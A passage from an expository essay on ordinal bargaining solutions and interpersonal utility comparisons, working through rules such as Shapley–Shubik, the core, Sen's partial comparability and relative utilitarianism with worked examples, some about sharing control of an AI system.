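In problem A, Dana, Eli and Fay divide one unit of a good, and each person's utility equals their share. Efficiency and symmetry require payoffs of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). In problem B, Dana's utility is 2/3 of her share, while Eli's and Fay's utilities are 2/3 of the square root of theirs. This changes the utility numbers but not how anyone ranks the shares, so an ordinal rule must again give each person a third of the good, with payoffs of about (0.22, 0.38, 0.38).

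But the utilities in B never add up to more than 1, so every payoff list available in B was also available in A. The list (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) is still available, with shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Under independence, removing other options should not change the choice, so the rule must also pick (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) in B. The rule therefore cannot satisfy both requirements. Nash bargaining satisfies independence and gives Dana half the good.

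Kıbrıs keeps ordinal invariance, efficiency and symmetry, but weakens independence. His version of independence applies only if the smaller problem still contains every frontier point that the Shapley–Shubik construction passes through. He calls these points the brace. In problem A, the brace includes (0, 1/2, 1/2) and (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). Problem B does not contain (0, 1/2, 1/2), so the choice can change without violating the weaker axiom.

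He proves that the Shapley–Shubik rule is the only three-person rule that satisfies ordinal invariance, efficiency, symmetry and this weaker axiom.

1. Relabel the problem so that the construction gives the same sequence of numbers as in problem A. The Shapley–Shubik outcome is then (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).
2. Enlarge the set of payoff lists by adding every version of it with the people's positions swapped. The larger problem is symmetric, and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) is still efficient, so efficiency and symmetry require any rule to pick it.
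3. Remove the added lists. The brace remains, so the weaker axiom requires the rule to keep the same choice.

The axiom cannot be much stronger. In an example from Kıbrıs, three people, here called Dana, Eli and Fay, can share 24 units, and the rule gives them 8 each. He then removes some outcomes that are poor for Dana, so if Dana gets nothing, Eli and Fay can have only 10 each instead of 12. This removes only one point of the brace, and (8, 8, 8) is still possible. But the construction now moves from (0, 0, 0) to (14, 10, 10), then to (9, 5, 5), and approaches (10⅔, 6⅔, 6⅔).

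Kıbrıs finds it intuitive that Dana gains, because every outcome he removed gave her less than Eli or Fay got. The example shows that the rule's result depends on what Eli and Fay could get at Dana's expense, even if they could never carry out that arrangement without her.

Kıbrıs (2004), in *Egalitarianism in ordinal bargaining*, reaches the same rule by replacing independence with monotonicity, which broadly means that people should not lose when the group's options improve. A family of ordinal and efficient rules satisfies his version of monotonicity, and the Shapley–Shubik rule is the only symmetric rule in that family. A stronger version leaves only rules that give one person everything.

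### From choosing outcomes to choosing rules

Without an axiom of this kind, there are already infinitely many ordinal, efficient and symmetric rules for three people. Some are hard to defend. Kıbrıs describes one that first relabels each problem as in step 1 of his proof. If the frontier crosses a certain line segment along which Fay gets nothing, the rule picks the crossing point. Otherwise it picks the outcome at which all three relabelled payoffs are equal.

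This rule counts as symmetric because the frontier of a symmetric problem never crosses the segment. But symmetry in this sense protects people only when the problem is symmetric. In some other problems, the rule gives Fay no more than she would have without an agreement, while the Shapley–Shubik rule gives all three people a relabelled payoff of 1/3.

With four or more people, even the Shapley–Shubik construction is no longer unique. Yves Sprumont gave a four-person example in 2000 in which step 2 has more than one solution. The sliding argument fails because fixing one person's payoff leaves a surface of possible outcomes instead of a curve.

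Safra and Samet prove that step 2 always has at least one solution, however many people there are. They take each person's lowest number across the solutions if the starting point is below the frontier, and the highest if it is above. Repeating this step leads to a point on the frontier. The lowest and highest numbers remain the lowest and highest after any increasing relabelling, so the rule doesn't depend on utility scales, as it would if it averaged the solutions.

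This is only one way to extend the rule. Samet and Safra (2005), in *A family of ordinal solutions to bargaining problems with many players*, constructed a continuum of rules, one for each number α from 0 to 1. They hold one person at the disagreement level and trace how the others' payoffs could grow as that person's claim falls. The frontier's exchange rates determine the direction of growth, and α determines how much weight one of the others receives relative to the rest. To avoid favouring any one of them, they repeat the calculation with each of the others in that role and take the highest or lowest results. They then combine the results from holding each person at the disagreement level in turn.

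Every value of α gives an ordinal, efficient rule that leaves nobody worse off than at the disagreement point. These rules also meet a stronger symmetry condition, because swapping people's names always swaps their payoffs. With three people, α = 1 gives the Shapley–Shubik rule. Samet and Safra note that this family leaves out many rules with the required properties. For example, changing α from one stage to the next produces more rules.

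All these rules agree whenever a problem can be relabelled into a symmetric one, as when people divide a single good. In other problems they can disagree, and nothing in the rankings favours one value of α over another. People could agree on a value before they know what they will be bargaining over. But once they know, each person will prefer the rule that gives them the better outcome, so they will argue about which rule to use instead.

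### Bringing intermediate coalitions back in

All these rules depend on what the whole group can achieve and what each person gets without an agreement, but not on what smaller groups can achieve. Suppose Dana, Eli and Fay can share 120 hours, and Dana and Eli could share 90 hours without Fay. The Shapley–Shubik rule gives each person 40 hours. Dana and Eli then have 80 hours between them, so they would do better to leave together. Any outcome in the core must give the two of them at least 90 hours, which leaves Fay with at most 30.

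In *Ordinal invariance in multicoalitional bargaining*, Kıbrıs (2004) tried to include such coalitions without giving up ordinal utilities. He starts from an NTU game in which each coalition has its own bargaining rule, and narrows Elaine Bennett's solution to make it ordinally invariant. He also shows that the Shapley–Shubik outcome of any bargaining problem is the limit of Bennett's solutions to a sequence of such games.

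Another approach adapts the Shapley value, which rewards people for what they add to each coalition. In exchange economies, what they add can be measured in the goods that people own. David Pérez-Castrillo and David Wettstein proposed an ordinal Shapley value of this kind in 2006. They built on the idea that an allocation is fair if everyone is as well off as they would be with the same fixed bundle of goods, and allowed for people who start with different amounts. However, their definition can leave people with negative amounts of a good.

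Pérez-Castrillo and Sun, in *The Proportional Ordinal Shapley Solution for Pure Exchange Economies*, avoid negative amounts by measuring each person's welfare as a multiple of the goods they originally owned. They assign every group a number called its potential, starting with 0 for the empty group. A person's contribution to a group is the group's potential minus its potential without that person. The potential must be set so that some efficient allocation makes each member exactly as well off as they would be with their original goods multiplied by their contribution.

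In one economy they describe, Dana and Eli each own 4 units of good A and 4 of good B, and Fay owns 2 of each. From *x* units of A and *y* of B, Dana gets a utility of 4*x* + *y*, Eli gets *x* + 4*y* and Fay gets *xy*.

| Group | Potential |
|---|---|
| Any one person | 1 |
| Dana and Eli | 2.6 |
| Fay with either Dana or Eli | 2.07 |
| All three | 3.65 |

When Dana and Eli trade by themselves, Dana takes all 8 units of A and Eli takes all 8 of B. Dana's utility rises from 20 to 32, the same as she would get from 1.6 times her original goods. Adding Eli's potential of 1 gives the pair a potential of 2.6.

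When all three trade, Dana's and Eli's contributions are each 3.65 − 2.07 = 1.58, and Fay's is 1.05. The efficient allocation that matches these contributions gives Dana 7.90 units of A, Eli 7.90 units of B and Fay 2.10 units of each. Relabelling anyone's utility would not change this result, because the calculation depends only on which bundles each person likes equally.

But this allocation isn't in the core, because Dana and Eli could get 8 units each by trading without Fay. Like the Shapley value for TU games, the solution gives Fay credit for what she could add to smaller groups, even if Dana and Eli don't need her.

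The method compares people's gains in proportion to their property instead of comparing their satisfactions. Anyone who adopts it has to argue that property is the right basis for comparison. It also requires goods that people can own separately, so it doesn't work for a setting that everyone shares.

### Finite lists of options

Shapley's impossibility result does not apply when the group has finitely many options. If an increasing relabelling maps a finite set of payoff lists onto itself, it leaves every list unchanged, so step 3 of Shapley's argument no longer rules anything out. Kıbrıs reports in his survey that many ordinal rules exist for such problems, including rules that use an option's position in each person's ranking.

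One such rule helps the person whose position is worst. John Conley and Simon Wilkie extended the egalitarian idea to finite sets in *The ordinal egalitarian bargaining solution for finite choice sets*. In a simple version, we find each option's lowest position in anyone's ranking and pick the option whose lowest position is highest. If options tie, we compare their second-lowest positions.

Suppose Dana and Eli must divide 100 hours in whole hours. They have 101 options and rank them in opposite orders, so the rule picks the middle option, which gives them 50 hours each. Now suppose the list includes every whole number of hours for Dana up to 20, but only multiples of ten after that. That leaves 29 options, and the middle one gives Dana 14 hours and Eli 86. Neither person's preferences have changed, and the equal split is still on the list.

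Small variations on a plan can have the same effect. If Ana, Ben and Chloe apply the rule to the two plans in their core, P and Q, they get P, because each plan is somebody's second choice but Q is the second choice of two people. We then add plan U, a version of Q that is slightly better for Chloe and slightly worse for the other two.

| Plan | Position for Ana | Position for Ben | Position for Chloe | Lowest position |
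|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Q | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| U | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The rule now picks Q. Deleting inefficient options first wouldn't prevent the switch, because Chloe prefers U to both P and Q. The core does not switch in this way. If Ben's loss from U is small enough that he still prefers it to running the smaller copy with Ana, U is in the core along with P and Q.

Whoever draws up the list can therefore influence the outcome of a rank-based rule without misrepresenting anyone's preferences. To prevent this, the group has to agree on the list in advance or measure sets of options in a way that doesn't depend on how finely they're divided, for example by volume in a continuous space of policies.

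## What the core relies on instead of comparisons

Most rules that choose a single outcome from people's rankings need an extra assumption that somebody could dispute, such as a value of α or an agreed list of options. The core doesn't need one, so we might hope to recommend it to people who disagree about how to weigh one person's welfare against another's.

1. The core uses no comparisons of utility between people.
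2. Such comparisons are unknowable, or at least open to dispute.
3. A method that avoids disputed comparisons takes no side between the people it serves.
4. We can therefore justify a core outcome to all of them without taking sides.

The first premise follows from the theorem on relabelling, and it lets us give people reasons they can check for themselves. If the group chooses Q, Ana may complain that she prefers P. We can answer that Q is better for her than working without the AI, that Ben would not leave with her to run the smaller copy, and that no other plan is better for all three. None of this requires knowing how much Chloe gains. We could defend P to Chloe in the same way. The other two premises are harder to defend.

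### Whether we can compare people's utilities

Even Jeremy Bentham, who founded modern utilitarianism, had doubts about adding up happiness. Binmore's *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (2009) opens with Bentham's remark that "you might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears".

Harsanyi (2008) replies in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that we make such comparisons all the time. Someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert will ask which friend would enjoy it most, and officials ask a similar question when they decide whom to help. In his account, a person's utility depends on their resources, *A*, and on the personal traits, *R*, that come from their genes, upbringing and experience. Psychological laws connect these to utility through a function *V*(*A*, *R*). *R* already includes all the differences between people, so *V* is the same for everybody. To compare Dana with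 Eli, we estimate *V* once with her resources and traits and once with his.

Harsanyi admits that we know little about *V* and will make mistakes, especially about people from other cultures. But a judgement can be mistaken only if it means something. He also concedes that we may be unable to make some comparisons. If a group claims to love a very obscure kind of abstract art, an outsider may be unable to tell whether its members enjoy it greatly or are deceiving themselves. He thinks that few moral or political decisions depend on such cases.

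In *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, List (2002) examines how much evidence it would take to settle a comparison. He starts with people's choices between options, adds their choices between lotteries, and then imagines a complete record of physical signs such as facial expressions, heart rates and brain activity. Choices alone don't establish how one person's utility scale relates to another's. The physical signs help only if we assume that utility produces them in the same way in everybody.

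Suppose Dana and Eli make the same choices and show the same physical signs. The economist William Stanley Jevons thought that one person might still feel everything a thousand times more strongly than another, and that nobody could ever discover it. Harsanyi answered in 1955, in a passage List quotes, that such a hidden difference is a "completely gratuitous hypothesis". A sceptic can reply that the evidence doesn't establish equal feeling either.

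List likens comparing people's utility to translating an unknown language. In an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine, a speaker says "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and Quine held that no observation could decide between them. Translators still manage by adopting sensible conventions. List argues that conventions can also make comparisons of utility possible, and he describes two. One is to assume that the same physical signs always indicate the same utility. The other is to treat certain conditions as equivalent for everyone.

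For example, a group might decide that moving from severe deprivation to having plenty is the same gain for every person. Each person's choices between lotteries then determine where every other outcome falls between those endpoints, as Ana's did for plan P. The group can compare Dana's position with Eli's, but only because it made a moral decision about the endpoints.

In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng also defends comparisons and argues that economists need them for questions about equality and distribution. He draws on Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. Using that increase as a common unit would require the further convention that one noticeable increase counts the same for everybody.

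Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, is more pessimistic about comparing how well people's preferences are satisfied, which many economists equate with their welfare. He argues that if utilities are ordinal, we can match two people only at the top or bottom of their rankings. Counting the options above and below an intermediate outcome doesn't help, because the count depends on which options are listed. He also rejects Harsanyi's function *V* because, although we know roughly what causes people's preferences, we have no laws for measuring on an impersonal scale how well those preferences are satisfied.

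Hausman thinks that if utilities are cardinal and have upper and lower limits, the only comparison that makes sense is to score the best outcome in each person's ranking as 1 and the worst as 0. Someone at 0 has no preferences satisfied, so nobody else can be lower.

The 0-to-1 rule has odd results. Suppose Dana and Eli live in identical flats. Dana can imagine owning a palace, while the best home Eli can imagine is a slightly larger flat. Her flat might score 0.5 and his 0.95, so Eli would count as much better off only because he imagines less. Hausman concludes that welfare is not the same as preference satisfaction. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, disputes his claim that the 0-to-1 rule is the only possible one. She also argues that if we reject every account of welfare that doesn't allow ethically acceptable comparisons, we may have to reject other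 plausible accounts too.

If Hausman is right, the core's reliance on preferences alone is a problem, because the core would ignore differences in welfare that preferences don't capture, even if we could compare them. The second premise therefore holds only in its weaker form, which is that comparisons of utility have a meaning but rely on conventions that other people may reject.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

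A group that refuses all such conventions has to give something up. Arrow's impossibility theorem concerns procedures that turn people's utilities into a single ranking of the options for the whole group. List states four conditions for such a procedure:

- It works for every possible combination of utilities.
- If everyone gets more utility from *x* than from *y*, the group ranks *x* above *y*.
- The group's ranking of *x* and *y* depends only on people's utilities for *x* and *y*.
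- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences always become the group's.

With three or more options, no procedure meets all four conditions if utilities are ordinal and we can't compare them between people. Majority voting meets the last three, but it doesn't always produce a ranking because of Condorcet cycles.

Sen showed that cardinal utilities alone don't avoid Arrow's impossibility theorem, but that comparing utility between people can. List adds that it can be enough to know only whether each person is above or below a shared zero line, which might separate pleasure from pain.

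| Information available | Can a procedure meet all four conditions? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ordinal utilities | No | None |
| Separate cardinal utilities | No | None |
| Utility levels compared between people | Yes | Help the worst-off first |
| Gains and losses compared between people | Yes | Maximise the sum |
| Each person's position above or below a shared zero line | Yes | Put the most people above the line, and break ties by Ana's preference |

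The core uses only separate ordinal utilities, yet it doesn't make anyone a dictator. One reason is that it selects a set of outcomes rather than ranking them. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe can change plans only if all three agree. They all prefer P to no agreement, but they disagree about whether P is better than T and whether T is better than no agreement. If we record each disagreement as a tie, P ties with T and T ties with no agreement, yet P beats no agreement. No consistent ranking has this pattern. The core can contain P and T but not the no-agreement outcome, because it doesn't have to rank them.

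The other reason is that the core uses information about what each coalition can do, which Arrow's procedures never receive. In the example, the core excludes T and R only because Chloe can work without the AI and because Ana and Ben own hardware. So except for outcomes the whole group would unanimously reject, what the core excludes depends on who can do what.

### Rights in place of comparisons

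What people can do depends on physical facts, such as how well a small copy of the AI would work, and on many legal ones. Ana and Ben can use the hardware without Chloe because they legally own it. Chloe can refuse T because nobody may force her to take part. The achievable sets *V*(*S*) therefore depend on who has which rights, and changing those rights can change the core even if everyone's preferences stay the same.

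| Rights | Core |
|---|---|
| Anyone may opt out, and nobody owns hardware | P, Q and R |
| Anyone may opt out, and Ana and Ben own hardware | P and Q |
| Any two people may impose a plan on the third | P |
| Chloe alone chooses the plan, and nobody may opt out | Q |
| Ana alone chooses the plan, and nobody may opt out | T |

Each plan is in the core under at least one of these arrangements, so people who disagree about whether P or Q is better could move their disagreement to the question of who should control the AI.

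Giving everyone equal power does not avoid this problem, because it is still a judgement about how much each person should count. Majority rule treats any two people as interchangeable with any other two. Proportional veto power, which gives each fraction of the people a veto over the same fraction of the options, makes a similar assumption. Under either rule, a person who would hardly notice the result has as much power as someone whose life depends on it. There are good moral arguments for equal power, and it resembles the convention, which Robbins accepted, that democracies treat citizens as equally capable of satisfaction. Someone also has to decide which units to count. Giving one vote to each household instead of each person, for example, moves power from large families to people who live alone.

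The third premise is therefore false. A method can avoid comparing utilities and still favour some people through the rights it assumes. The argument supports only the narrower conclusion that, without comparing utilities, we can justify a core outcome to people who accept the rights it depends on.

Relying on rights instead of comparisons of welfare is still useful if people find rights easier to agree on, and in many cases they do. A court can establish who owns a computer much more easily than who would enjoy it more. Neighbours can accept a rule about noise after midnight without agreeing on how much each suffers from it.

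*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes a related proposal for AI. It argues that each AI system should follow standards suited to its role, such as the role of an assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on those standards. An AI serving many people would follow these standards rather than try to satisfy an aggregate of those people's preferences. The paper argues that this would let people with different values benefit from AI while limiting the harm it does.

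Their argument is philosophical and does not show how often people would agree. The negotiations would also need a fallback for when people fail to agree, and anyone content with that fallback can hold out for standards that suit them.

### When one person has much more at stake

The right to refuse can protect a person from disaster, but it can also prevent others from being rescued. Suppose Dana and Eli share a server, and either can veto any change to how it works. They consider two proposals separately.

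- **Proposal 1** gives priority to Dana's heart monitor, which will otherwise fail. Eli's videos would take a second longer to load.
- **Proposal 2** makes Dana's videos load a second faster. Eli's heart monitor, which currently works, would fail.

In both cases, Dana prefers the change and Eli prefers the status quo, so a rule that uses only these rankings must accept both proposals or reject both. Eli loses his monitor if it accepts them, and Dana loses hers if it rejects them. Because each person has a veto, the core contains only the status quo in both cases, so Dana loses her monitor to save Eli one second.

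Cardinal utilities don't solve this, because we still can't compare Dana's unit with Eli's. If we add a third outcome, losing one's savings, we might find that Dana would accept a large risk of it in return for a working monitor, while Eli would accept almost no risk of it to save a second. But to conclude that Dana has more at stake than Eli, we have to assume that losing their savings would be about equally bad for both. This assumption is again a convention of the kind List describes.

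Sometimes people can show how much is at stake by trading. If Dana can pay Eli, she will offer him more than a second of his time is worth to him. They can also trade one decision for another. Suppose each has a monitor that is about to fail, so they consider proposal 1 together with a matching proposal that gives Eli's monitor priority. They rank the four possible packages as follows.

| Package | Dana's ranking | Eli's ranking |
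|---|---|---|
| Priority for Dana's monitor only | 1 | 4 |
| Priority for both monitors | 2 | 2 |
| Status quo | 3 | 3 |
| Priority for Eli's monitor only | 4 | 1 |

Eli vetoes the first package and Dana vetoes the last. Both prefer priority for both monitors to the status quo, so priority for both is the only core outcome. If they instead considered proposal 2 together with its mirror image, each would lose a monitor and gain a second. Both would prefer the status quo, so it would be the only core outcome. Neither result requires comparing Dana's stakes with Eli's. The rankings of packages show how much each person cares about a monitor relative to their own videos, which is enough to determine the core here.

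This works only if each person has something the other wants. If Eli has no heart condition and Dana has no money, she can't offer him anything. A law that gives medical devices priority would protect her without any bargaining. But whoever writes that law must first decide that one person's working monitor matters more than another person's faster video.

### Strong fallback positions

Even when people can trade, those who would lose less if they failed to agree can often get better terms. Braithwaite's *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955) considers two neighbours who disturb each other by playing music. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) calls him the first professional philosopher to apply formal game theory to a problem in ethics.

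Luke plays classical piano and Matthew plays jazz trumpet. Luke prefers silence to both of them playing at once, while Matthew prefers the reverse, so Matthew can more easily threaten to play regardless. Braithwaite's solution gives Matthew more evenings to play than Luke.

Suppes (1958), in his *Review of Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, explains how the method works:

1. Measure each man's preferences by offering him lotteries.
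2. Put the two scales into a common unit.
3. Work out how large an advantage each man could secure over the other if they competed instead of cooperating.
4. Choose the best schedule for both that keeps this relative advantage.

Braithwaite obtained the common unit of utility by assuming that the two musicians gain equally when one of them drops his cautious strategy and tries to limit the other's payoff, while the other remains cautious. Braithwaite's arbitration therefore both rewards threats and compares utilities. Suppes thought the geometrical defence of this assumption was unlikely to persuade the musicians.

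Matthew's threat has less influence on the core. Suppose each man would rather listen to the other play alone than have silence or have both play at once. Then both men prefer to replace any evening of silence or simultaneous playing with one on which only one of them plays. When exactly one man plays each evening, any change that helps one man hurts the other. The core therefore contains every such schedule, from one in which Luke always plays to one in which Matthew always does.

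Matthew's threat would narrow the core only if carrying it out were better for him than one of these schedules. If he enjoyed playing against Luke more than listening to him, he would block any schedule that gave Luke nearly every evening.

Fallback positions can make a much bigger difference. If Dana would get 80 of the 100 hours of computing time without an agreement, because she inherited a server, every division in the core gives her at least 80 hours, even if Eli needs the time far more.

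John Rawls discussed Braithwaite's musicians in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and criticised this way of settling disputes. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka 2025) quotes a later book in which Rawls writes that giving to people according to their threat advantage "is not the basis of political justice". Rawls argued that a fair agreement on a society's basic rules must remove the bargaining advantages that people inherit from that society's history.

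We can answer Rawls by keeping the core and changing what people get if they fail to agree. The law could set this fallback, or it could give people equal shares. Otsuka measures the gains from cooperation from a starting point of equal division. In the earlier economy, where one person owned all of good A and the other all of good B, the core allowed either person to end up with everything. If each person starts with half of both goods, neither will accept a trade that brings the product of their amounts of A and B below 0.25, so the core contains only the equal division.

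For a shared policy, an equal share could mean an equal chance to choose. Suppose nobody owns separate hardware, and if Ana, Ben and Chloe fail to agree, a lottery with equal odds picks one of them to choose the plan. Ana would choose T, Ben P and Chloe Q. If the printed utilities now represent each person's choices between lotteries, this lottery gives Ana an expected utility of about 8.7, Ben 6 and Chloe 3.7. Every other plan or lottery gives at least one of them less, so this lottery is the only core outcome.

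In both examples, the fallback alone determines the outcome, so the case for the outcome is only as strong as the case for the fallback. Equal shares are also open to dispute, because an equal share of computing time is worth little to someone whose disability prevents them from using the computer. Rawls proposed comparing primary goods, such as rights, opportunities and income, instead of utilities. List notes that people's incomes are fairly easy to compare, but that income may not be what matters morally.

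### People who cannot act

Infants and people who haven't been born can't carry out a plan or refuse to take part in one. Suppose Dana and Eli can use all the water in an aquifer or save half for Fay, who will be born in fifty years. If both slightly prefer to use it all, they block the plan to save half. Fay can't block anything, so the core leaves her with no water, however badly she will need it.

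The law could appoint a guardian to act for Fay. If the guardian can stop Dana and Eli from taking more than half the water, the core contains only the plan that saves half. But the guardian has to guess what Fay will want, and somebody has to decide how much of the water the guardian may protect. We can't use the core to decide that amount, because we have to know the guardian's powers before we can work out the core.

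## What partial comparisons between people would settle

Someone writing a law that puts heart monitors before videos has to compare two people's stakes, but not exactly. They only need to be confident that a working monitor matters more to Dana than one second matters to Eli. We can often rule out some exchange rates between people's utilities without knowing the right one.

### A range of weights

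Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, pointed out that economists had studied only two extremes, in which people's welfare is either fully comparable or not comparable at all. For the cases in between, he proposed weighting each person's utility and allowing a range of reasonable weights instead of a single fixed set. One outcome ranks above another if its weighted total is larger under every set of weights in the range. If which total is larger depends on the weights chosen, the two outcomes stay unranked.

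Sen's best-known example is Nero playing music while Rome burned. Suppose Nero gained 10 units of utility from the fire and each of 500,000 other Romans lost 10. The fire raises the weighted total only if Nero's weight is more than 500,000 times the average weight of the others. Anyone who finds such a large weight unreasonable can condemn the fire without knowing the correct weights.

The same method can narrow down the possible divisions of a resource. Dana and Eli again have 100 hours of computing time and get nothing without an agreement, but now Dana's utility from *x* hours is √*x* and Eli's from *y* hours is √*y*. Dana's weight is 1 and Eli's is *w*. The weighted total, √*x* + *w*√*y*, is largest when a little more time would add as much to Dana's term as to Eli's, so 1/(2√*x*) = *w*/(2√*y*). Then *y* = *w*²*x*, and Dana gets 100/(1 + *w*²) hours. We keep every division that maximizes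 the weighted total for some *w* in the range.

| Reasonable weights for Eli | Hours for Dana |
|---|---|
| Any positive number | Anything between 0 and 100 |
| 1/2 to 2 | 20 to 80 |
| 0.8 to 1.25 | 39 to 61 |
| Exactly 1 | 50 |

With no limit on *w*, every division that gives both people some time remains possible, so the weights barely narrow the core. Ruling out weights below 1/2 and above 2 removes 40 of the 100 hours from the range. Later evidence can shrink the range further but cannot reverse a ranking that already holds under every weight.

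Even less precise comparisons can sometimes settle competing claims. If Dana could get 85 hours without an agreement, the core would contain only divisions that give her at least 85. Every weight between 1/2 and 2 would then select the division that gives Eli as much as the core allows, which is 85 hours for Dana and 15 for Eli.

For the earlier choice between policies P (6, 2) and Q (4, 5), the weighted totals are 6 + 2*w* and 4 + 5*w*, so Q is better whenever *w* is above 2/3. A range for *w* from 0.8 to 1.25 settles the choice for Q, but a range from 1/2 to 2 does not settle it. The choice between Ana, Ben and Chloe's plans P and Q is harder to settle because the plans have the same total under equal weights. Q wins if Chloe's weight is slightly higher than the others', and P wins if it is slightly lower. Only evidence that her weight is higher or that it is lower would help.

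A narrow range of weights can also fail to narrow the outcomes. If Dana's and Eli's utilities were equal to their hours, Dana would get everything at any weight below 1, and Eli would get everything at any weight above 1. At exactly 1, every division would be equally good, so a range from 0.8 to 1.25 would rule out none of them. The range of weights narrowed the possible divisions earlier only because each extra hour was worth less than the one before.

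Discarding every option that is not best under any weight can also remove compromises. Suppose the only options give Dana and Eli (10, 0), (0, 10) or (4, 4), and *w* may be anything from 1/2 to 2. The compromise never has the largest weighted total, but it beats (10, 0) when *w* is 2 and (0, 10) when *w* is 1/2. Sen's ranking therefore leaves it unranked against both, and a group that wants to discard it needs a further reason. Lotteries, if possible, provide one, because a coin toss between the extremes gives each person an expected utility of 5 rather than 4.

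The weights can vary from choice to choice. Blackorby (1975), in *Degrees of Cardinality and Aggregate Partial Orderings*, proposed giving people more say on the questions they feel more strongly about, relative to some norm. Someone then has to choose the norm, and that choice partly determines how much each person counts, as choosing fixed weights would.

### Evidence about the weights

We can't learn *w* from lotteries, so we need an assumption that links Dana's and Eli's scales, such as one of the conventions that List and Ng describe. Partial comparison lets us use several of these conventions without deciding which is correct.

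Suppose we treat going from no hours to 100 as an equal gain for both people, which makes *w* equal to 1. We could instead count the improvements each person can notice between those endpoints. If Dana notices 20 and Eli notices 25, and each noticeable improvement counts the same, *w* is 1.25. A third method, based on physical signs of satisfaction, might give 0.8. If the group takes all three methods seriously, *w* ranges from 0.8 to 1.25, and the group can reject policy P without choosing a method.

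The time people take to choose is another possible source. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that response times can carry information about the strength of preferences that the choices leave out. A quick answer may mean that the person sees a large difference between the options. But Eli may just read faster than Dana, so we would first have to compare each person's time with how long they usually take. This puts both people on a common scale of speed, but we would still have to assume that equal speeds on that scale indicate equal strength of feeling.

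People can also dispute the limits of a range. Admitting one more method that puts *w* at 0.5 would bring P back, and the group cannot determine by experiment whether to admit it. Still, people who disagree about the exact weight may find it easier to agree on which weights are absurd.

### Scaling everyone from 0 to 1

If the group wants a single outcome from the core, it can also fix the weights by a rule. Relative utilitarianism scales each person's utilities over their options from 0 to 1, following the rule Hausman considered, and then adds them. Dhillon and Mertens (1999) showed in *Relative Utilitarianism* that this is the only rule for ranking lotteries that satisfies certain weakened versions of Arrow's conditions.

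When the options are P, Q and no agreement, Dana's best option gives her 6 and Eli's gives him 5, so we divide her numbers by 6 and his by 5. If we add policy R, which gives Dana 0 and Eli 20, R becomes Eli's best option, and we have to divide his numbers by 20 instead.

| Policy | Utilities for Dana and Eli | Scaled total without R | Scaled total with R |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (6, 2) | 1.40 | 1.10 |
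| Q | (4, 5) | 1.67 | 0.92 |
| R | (0, 20) | – | 1.00 |

Adding R changes the choice from Q to P, although nobody's preference between P and Q has changed and the group doesn't choose R. Eli's weight relative to Dana's has fallen from 1.2 to 0.3, below the threshold of 2/3. Dana therefore benefits from putting R on the list, even though R is the best policy for Eli and gives Dana nothing.

Limiting the list to core outcomes would not prevent this, because the core now consists of P, Q and R. R is in the core because it leaves Dana no worse off than no agreement would, and no other policy is better for both people.

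Dhillon and Mertens regard this kind of dependence as unavoidable. If the evidence for comparisons comes only from people's own preferences, we can't say how much Dana prefers P to Q without measuring the difference against other options. A rule that uses such comparisons must therefore violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. A group can limit the problem by fixing the endpoints in advance, but its members then have to agree on them.

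Normalising everyone's utilities to the same range implicitly assumes that going from worst to best matters equally for everyone. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, collects reasons for accepting such a normalisation. It gives people an equal say, much as one vote each does, and nobody can gain influence by multiplying all their reported utilities by ten. These are good reasons to use it in a voting procedure, but they do not show that a person choosing between two similar films has as much at stake as a person choosing between two medical treatments.

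### Equal gains and the nucleolus

Another approach is to give people equal gains over the disagreement point. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) describes the usual rule, which is to choose a Pareto optimal outcome that makes the smaller gain as large as possible. With square-root utilities and a common unit, Dana and Eli get 50 hours each.

Here the comparison is explicit, because applying the rule requires knowing which gains are equal. But the comparison alone does not determine the division. If one unit of Eli's utility is worth two of Dana's, maximising the total gives Eli 80 hours, because he gets more from them. Equalising gains gives him 20, because he needs fewer hours to gain as much as Dana. People who agree about *w* can still disagree about whether a higher *w* entitles Eli to more time or less.

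The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each person the same fraction of the largest gain they could get, so changing Dana's unit of utility doesn't affect the division. But the rule treats everyone's largest possible gain as equally important, which is close to the assumption behind relative utilitarianism.

We could instead look for the outcome that is safest from blocking, as the nucleolus does in TU games. One version for NTU games gives every coalition a safety margin, which is the smallest amount that would leave no member worse off from leaving if we added the same amount to each member's payoff from leaving. We then choose the core outcome whose smallest margin is largest, and use the next smallest margins to break ties.

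For Ana, Ben and Chloe, the smallest margin is 1 under both P and Q. Under P, Chloe has 3 and would have 2 alone. Under Q, Ben has 7 and would have 6 if he ran the smaller copy with Ana. If we double Ben's numbers, the smallest margin rises to 2 under Q and stays at 1 under P, so the rule picks Q. If we double Chloe's numbers instead, the smallest margin rises only under P, so the rule picks P. Choosing the larger safety margin therefore involves comparing Ben's potential loss with Chloe's, even though a coalition's safety margin may sound like a fact about stability.

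### Lotteries and further votes

A lottery over the core needs no comparison of utility between people, but somebody has to set the odds. With equal odds, P and Q each have a 50 per cent chance. If the group adds U, the slight variation on Q from the discussion of rank-based rules, equal odds give Q and U a combined chance of two thirds.

Drawing a person at random and letting them choose from the core avoids this. Ana and Ben would choose P, and Chloe would choose Q or U, so P has a two-thirds chance of being chosen with or without U. The rule gives each person equal power, however much they have at stake.

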